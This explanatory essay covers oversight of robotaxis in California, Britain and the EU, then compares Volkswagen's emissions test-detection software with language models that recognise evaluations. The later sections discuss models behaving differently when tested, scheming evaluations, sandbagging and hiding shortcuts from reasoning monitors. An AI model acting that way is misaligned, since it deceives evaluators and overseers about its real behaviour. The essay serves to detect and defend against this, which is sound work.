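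Such an alarm is useful only if the company can act on it, for example by sending no more cars into the area. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, which should prevent another 53-minute phone wait. Officials could also mark the affected streets as an area to avoid. That would keep other cars out, but a car waiting for permission to cross a junction might still be stuck.

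The new immobilisation reports could miss most of a similar event. They sensibly record whether several cars from one company were stuck within 50 metres of each other. But a car that waits and then drives on by itself does not count as immobilised, and Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips. The DMV would have learned much more from a separate count of all stops longer than two minutes.

### Who should hold the crash video?

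On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise's later recall report described the second movement, a fallback that made the crash worse, as an attempt to pull out of traffic.

The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after accusing the company of pausing the crash video before the dragging. Cruise said at the time it had shown the whole recording. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation.

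California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires driverless cars to have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. This requirement would not have settled the dispute, because the dragging happened after the collision. The DMV may also ask for later footage, but it can get only what the company has kept.

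A better rule would require the company to keep everything recorded from 30 seconds before the impact until a person took charge of the car. After any crash with an injury, the company could automatically send the regulator a complete copy, before anyone could choose which part to show.

Sending the DMV all footage from every car would be excessive, because the cameras also record passengers and passers-by. For less serious events, the company could keep the video and immediately send the DMV a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Cutting or changing a single frame would produce a different number, so the DMV could later verify that it had received the original. The DMV could not tell from the hash whether the camera was working or the company had saved the right period, so the rule would still have to specify which recordings to keep.

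### Britain's powers over companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company more responsible for its vehicles while they are in use. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It must also monitor how the vehicles perform on the road and publish yearly reports.

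The Act lets the government demand information from a company, require people to attend interviews and, with a warrant, search business premises. If a vehicle breaks traffic law or stops meeting the standard, the government can order the company to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It can also fine the company, whereas a Californian notice carries no fine.

The Act also addresses the problem the Cruise case exposed. A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, can commit a crime, and so can the senior person responsible for that information. For an individual manager deciding how much of a crash video to show regulators, the threat of prosecution is probably a stronger deterrent than California's main sanction, the loss of the company's permit.

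In Britain, separate inspectors will investigate selected incidents to find out why they happened, as already happens with air and rail accidents. Their job is to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. They can examine the vehicle, the company's records and the decisions behind a software release, so they could discover that a car was stuck because a remote-assistance centre had too few staff. A Californian officer at the roadside could not discover this, and a British constable there would probably not know much more.

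Most of these powers are not yet in use. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government announced that pilot taxi and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026 under a permit scheme. It is therefore still unknown whether the inspectors will have enough skilled staff or whether the fines will be large enough to matter.

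### A software check at the European garage

The European Union already requires regular roadworthiness tests. An ordinary car must have its first test within four years and another at least every two years after that, while a taxi needs one every year. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed extending these tests to cover more electronic safety systems, such as driver assistance, and the integrity of software that affects safety or emissions. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before such a proposal becomes law.

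Under the proposal, an inspector could connect a device to the car, read its stored faults and check whether its safety software was the approved version. These checks could reveal a disabled safety function, an update that failed halfway, or software that an owner had altered. A California police officer cannot perform them during a traffic stop. Inspectors also examine cars that no officer has seen break a traffic law.

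An approved version can still be faulty, as Pony.ai's released software was in Fremont. Checking the version also would not detect a shortage of remote staff. The inspector needs reference data and access codes from the manufacturer, so how useful the test is depends on how much the manufacturer must disclose.

The gap between yearly tests is a bigger problem for software than for brakes. A yearly test finds faults six months late on average. If the manufacturer issues an update every month, about eleven of every twelve versions will be replaced before an inspector sees them on that car. The car could send the regulator its software version after every update, which would remove most of the delay without a visit to the garage. A garage inspection would still be better for finding a camera refitted at the wrong angle after someone replaced the windscreen.

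## Systems that behave differently under test: Volkswagen's diesels and language models

A garage that checked the software version in a Volkswagen diesel would have found nothing wrong, because the company's released software included the code for cheating on emissions tests. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars ran their full emissions controls only during tests. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty over a scheme to sell about 590,000 such cars in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

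Language models, too, can often tell a test from ordinary use, although nobody programmed them to. If a system behaves better when somebody is checking, a good test result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### How the cars recognised a test

To approve a car, a laboratory puts it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 kilometres and averages 34 km/h. Publishing the schedule lets anyone repeat the test fairly, but it also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise the test.

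The EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists some of the signals the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run, and the air pressure. In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, explained how the code combined such signals. They worked from engine software and technical documents, many of which circulate among people who modify their cars. The documents call the test mode the "acoustic condition", and it works like this:

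1. When the engine starts, the software checks the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. Nearly any normal start passes, though the minimum pressure of 795 hectopascals excludes places higher than about 2,000 metres. If everything is in range, the car begins in test mode.
2. As the car moves, the software compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each test it knows, it stores a minimum and a maximum distance at every moment.
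3. If the car goes outside the range for one test, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive.
4. When it has ruled out every test, it switches to road mode.

Suppose one stored test allows a distance of 5 to 7 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that has covered 2 kilometres in traffic or 16 kilometres on a motorway is outside that range. The number of stored tests grew from five in 2007 to ten in a 2014 version for the Passat.

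That version also used the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software ruled out three of its ten stored tests. Contag and colleagues found this feature in four pieces of software apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating the cars. The Truth About Cars' article on the US indictment, *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016), reports that Volkswagen presented a 2014 software update as a repair, when its purpose was to recognise tests more accurately.

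Volkswagen's software started in test mode and left it only when the drive no longer fitted any known test. This default ensured that a test was never misclassified as ordinary driving. The opposite error was harmless to the scheme, because a slow drive misclassified as a test only made the car run cleanly for a few kilometres. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the engine computer could treat a car with its air conditioning on as not being tested.

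### Nothing for the diagnostics to report

In test mode, the software changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust gas it sent back through the cylinders. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the car's particle filter. On the road, the software let the engine emit more nitrogen oxides, which made the filter last longer. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that, with the test settings in normal use, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the 120,000 the law required.

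American rules also require an on-board diagnostic system that can monitor every part involved in controlling emissions. Yet when researchers at West Virginia University scanned two Volkswagens and a BMW before testing them on the road, they found no fault codes, probably because nothing had broken. A diagnostic system detects parts that don't respond correctly to signals from the engine software, and in the Volkswagens the software was signaling for less pollution control.

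According to a plea agreement between the US Department of Justice and IAV, an engineering contractor half-owned by Volkswagen, the project began in 2006 after Volkswagen supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new American limits and attract enough buyers. IAV's engineers then knowingly helped to design software that recognised the published tests, and travelled to the United States to check that it worked.

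### Three cars on the road

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* sixteen months before the EPA's accusation. They had measured emissions from three diesel cars outside the laboratory, using portable instruments on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work from West Virginia University. The report does not name the cars, but slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), identify them.

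The five test routes included a motorway between Ontario, California, and Los Angeles, a hilly road to Mount Baldy, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | Official test on a dynamometer | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
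| VW Passat | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, six times the limit and about 16 times its laboratory result. But on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, they stayed within the limit.

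Wear could not easily explain the gap, since all three cars had low mileage. Cold engines usually pollute more, but they could not explain it either, because the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines. Still, the BMW exceeded the limit tenfold in hard driving on the hilly route, and nobody has proved that it cheated. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements gave regulators a reason to investigate, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the cheating software.

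The project's award of about $69,000 was small by industry standards. The EPA had already tested heavy trucks on the road, but not diesel cars, which produced less than 1 percent of the nitrogen oxides from American vehicles. This was a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it meant that nobody at the agency was comparing diesel cars' road emissions with their laboratory results, which would have exposed Volkswagen.

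### What regulators changed

A week after its accusation, the EPA began to test every 2015 and 2016 diesel car model on sale in the country with procedures designed to find such software. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) told manufacturers that it would use enhanced procedures too. On 2 November, 38 days after the new tests began, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with a larger 3.0-litre engine as well, according to an official release on ScienceBlog. CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* lists models from Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. The cheating in the smaller engines had gone unpunished since the 2009 model year.

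European officials were already considering road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars in Europe and the United States, and most of the organisations that supplied the European data were helping the European Commission add road tests to its approval rules. The rules now include those tests. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan.

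Few of those results led to an outcome like Volkswagen's in America. Manufacturers argued that the law allowed their cars to reduce pollution controls in some conditions, and some exemptions are legitimate. A road test can show that a car pollutes more than it did in the laboratory, but officials then have to decide whether the manufacturer had a lawful reason.

Road tests can also become predictable. If the rules fix the temperature, length and range of speeds, a manufacturer can design for those conditions. Contag and colleagues found a simple example in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard laboratory test. A regulator could catch this by letting some tests run on for another half-hour without telling the manufacturer which ones. (Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could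 detect a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged the device when the paper appeared.)

Other researchers have tried to make the search more systematic. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) proposes a seven-step method for testing vehicles and applies it to two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, repeated the road and laboratory comparison on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles.

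Contag and colleagues searched the code instead. Their program analysed 924 software files and found a potential Volkswagen-style cheat in 406 of them. It took less than two minutes per file on average, which is far quicker than testing a car. However, the program looks for stored curves of time and distance, so it would miss Fiat's timer. It also needs the software, which manufacturers do not normally publish.

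### Language models that recognise tests

During a test, Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, wrote that somebody might have inserted the passage it had to find "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025, when they gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them which were tests. The best overall score was 0.83, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at LASR Labs and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports these results and updates the method.

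The new study uses 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that identify it as a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model because a set that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

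The overall result is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three test transcripts score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and two real ones score 0.4 and 0. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the result is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. If asking about tests made the model more suspicious and raised every score by 0.2, the result would not change, because the scores would stay in the same order.

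Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers scored highest in its family, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All three developers have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

The models seem to use many cues at once to recognize tests. Real users write informally and react to what they have just read, while test questions often look planned. A model's answer can also depend on what the researcher asks. When asked about the motive behind one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure its performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified a test more than 89 percent of the time. Both answers are reasonable if the test uses a real programming problem.

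Some of the apparent skill may come from the way researchers collect the transcripts. Six models judged real conversations produced by each of the six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most natural. Which model wrote the answers explained 11 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. If a researcher takes test transcripts from one model and real ones from another, a judge may tell them apart partly by recognising which model wrote them.

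A model can make tests misleading even if it often misjudges whether it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 percent of tests and 20 percent of real conversations. It never breaks a certain rule when it suspects a test, and breaks it 5 percent of the time otherwise. It will break the rule in 1 percent of tests and 4 percent of real conversations, so the tests understate the problem by a factor of four. Like Volkswagen's software, such a model can mistake much of its ordinary work for a test and still do well in tests.

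### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. They treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Li and colleagues also review work on models' written reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, reports that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. But the absence of such a remark does not prove that a model failed to recognise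 a test, because models that answer without written reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time.

A model's remark that it may be in a test is also weak evidence that the suspicion changed what it did next. Suppose a model behaves well in 95 percent of the runs in which it mentions a test and in 80 percent of the others. Recognising the test may have improved its behaviour, or the model may have mentioned tests mostly in crude scenarios where the right choice was obvious and it would have behaved well anyway.

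To separate the two, a researcher can prepare two versions of the same task, with and without signs of a test, and randomly choose which one each run uses. If the true rates of rule-breaking are 1 and 4 percent, as in the example above, each version needs about 420 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate. Changing only the signs is hard. Replacing an obviously invented company with a plausible one, for example, may also make the possible harm seem worse, so the researcher should try several different signs.

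The same approach works for a car. A tester can drive the official schedule on the rollers, then drive its sections in another order, so the distance covered no longer fits the stored test. If emissions rise to 20 times their earlier level, a different load on the engine is unlikely to be the reason.

Li and colleagues report that several teams, including Anthropic's, have altered activations linked to test recognition inside models and found that this changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that recognition can affect behaviour, because the text of the task stays the same. A good experiment also needs a control in which researchers disturb unrelated activations by the same amount, since almost any disturbance might change what a model does. Recognition may also explain less of a model's behaviour than its own statements suggest. Claude Mythos 5, for example, usually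 attacked even when a simulation seemed less likely.

### Planned cheating and learned recognition

People wrote Volkswagen's software deliberately and gave it a stored list of tests, so a prosecutor could ask who ordered it. The language models that Li and colleagues discuss contain no known comparable instruction, and their ability to recognize tests seems to develop during training. Li and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how others would judge its work after training that aimed only to improve its abilities. A developer that trains models on many test-like tasks may encourage this unintentionally, but it still has a duty to check for it.

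Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner, so regulators knew that the true emissions were at least as high as the test result. A language model, by contrast, may behave better when its input suggests that somebody is watching, or worse when its input suggests that nothing real is at stake. It may also use information about the test to cheat, or deliberately do badly in a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test cannot tell whether its score is too high or too low.

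The cause is also harder to find in a language model than in Volkswagen's diesels. Contag and colleagues identified the part of the code that stored the test schedules. With an open-weight model, researchers can train a detector to find signs of test recognition in the model's activations, as one team has done with Meta's Llama 3.3. But even a developer with full access to its model can't remove the behavior by deleting a line of code.

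### Disguising the test

Building a test from real conversations makes it harder to recognise. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed a version of this in 2025. The tester removes the last reply from a real conversation, has the new model write a replacement and examines it. The user never receives the new reply, so a bad one does no direct harm.

The disguise is imperfect because the earlier replies still come from another model. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages, the original model's identity still affected how real the conversation seemed. The method also uses people's private conversations, which requires either their consent or careful removal of personal details. It is also poorly suited to rare dangers. If a situation arises once in 100,000 conversations, a tester who wants 1,000 examples has to search 100 million.

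Random timing helps against people who can prepare for a known date, as truck operators can before an announced inspection week. It helps less with a language model, which often has no memory of previous conversations and recognises a test from its content. Random timing can also make it harder for the provider of a hosted model to treat audit queries differently, if the queries also look ordinary. However, it makes coverage uneven. If checks arrive at random and average one a month, about one gap in 20 will last more than three months, so an operator may want to set a maximum interval as well.

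Monitoring a system during ordinary work removes the need for a realistic test. A monitor can check real sessions for rule-breaking, just as an instrument in the boot of a car can measure emissions on the road. But there is usually no known right answer to compare with, reviewers see private material, and the harm may already have happened by the time they find it. A model can also stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning while still taking them, so the monitor has to check the finished work too.

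An operator could make the comparison that exposed Volkswagen, between behaviour in and out of a test, by counting the same type of error in its tests and in a random sample of real sessions. Reading 420 real sessions at ten minutes each would take one person 70 hours. The operator should investigate a large gap, but the gap would not prove that the system behaved differently because it recognised the tests. Real tasks may be harder, as the road to Mount Baldy was for the BMW. If an operator has the staff time, this comparison is probably the best place to start, because it can reveal a misleading test even if nobody knows which cue the system used to recognise it.

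Realistic probes become dangerous when a system can act. To find out whether an agent would delete a customer's records, a tester has to give it records to delete. Real records might be lost, but an invented customer with three records and no history looks like a test. A copy of the real database, isolated from the live one, is safer, but it costs money to maintain and contains the same personal data, which the tester has to protect. The tester also has to check that the copy is isolated, as the accidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises showed.

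Deceptive tests also have drawbacks. An employee who receives a staged complaint may spend an afternoon on it while a real customer waits. A model that meets many staged emergencies in training may learn to treat real ones as staged. Developers may also want models to trust what they are told about their situation, and frequent lies make that harder. Telling a model that some requests are tests, without saying which, would be more honest, but it might make the model suspicious of everything.

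### A broken sensor cannot choose to pass

An engineer responsible for sensors could fairly object that whether a system recognises a test matters little when checking for impairment. A camera that points half a degree to one side is equally misaligned during an inspection and on the motorway, and a faulty processor does not start multiplying correctly when it is tested. By this argument, disguised probes are a resource-intensive way to detect misbehaviour, and an open test with a known answer is enough to find a temporary malfunction.

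The engineer is right about most broken parts. Volkswagen's cars were not impaired, because they had never met the emissions limit in normal driving and no repair would have returned them to a cleaner state. To find a crooked camera, an inspector should set up a board at a measured position and not worry about whether the truck can detect that it is being tested.

The argument is weaker when somebody has a reason to hide the fault. A manufacturer can write software that uses a backup sensor during inspections and the worn one on the road. Volkswagen's 2014 update shows that a company can add test-detecting software to cars that customers already own. A test can also suppress a fault by accident, as the extra checks did on one faulty training machine.

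A language model could have a real malfunction and also recognize when it is being tested. A bad update might make it careless with ordinary requests but leave it careful enough on an obvious benchmark to get its usual score. This is a guess, but an operator could test it with little effort by asking the same questions before and after each update, both as a plain benchmark and in the words of a hurried customer. If only the score on the customer version falls, the benchmark alone would have missed the fault.
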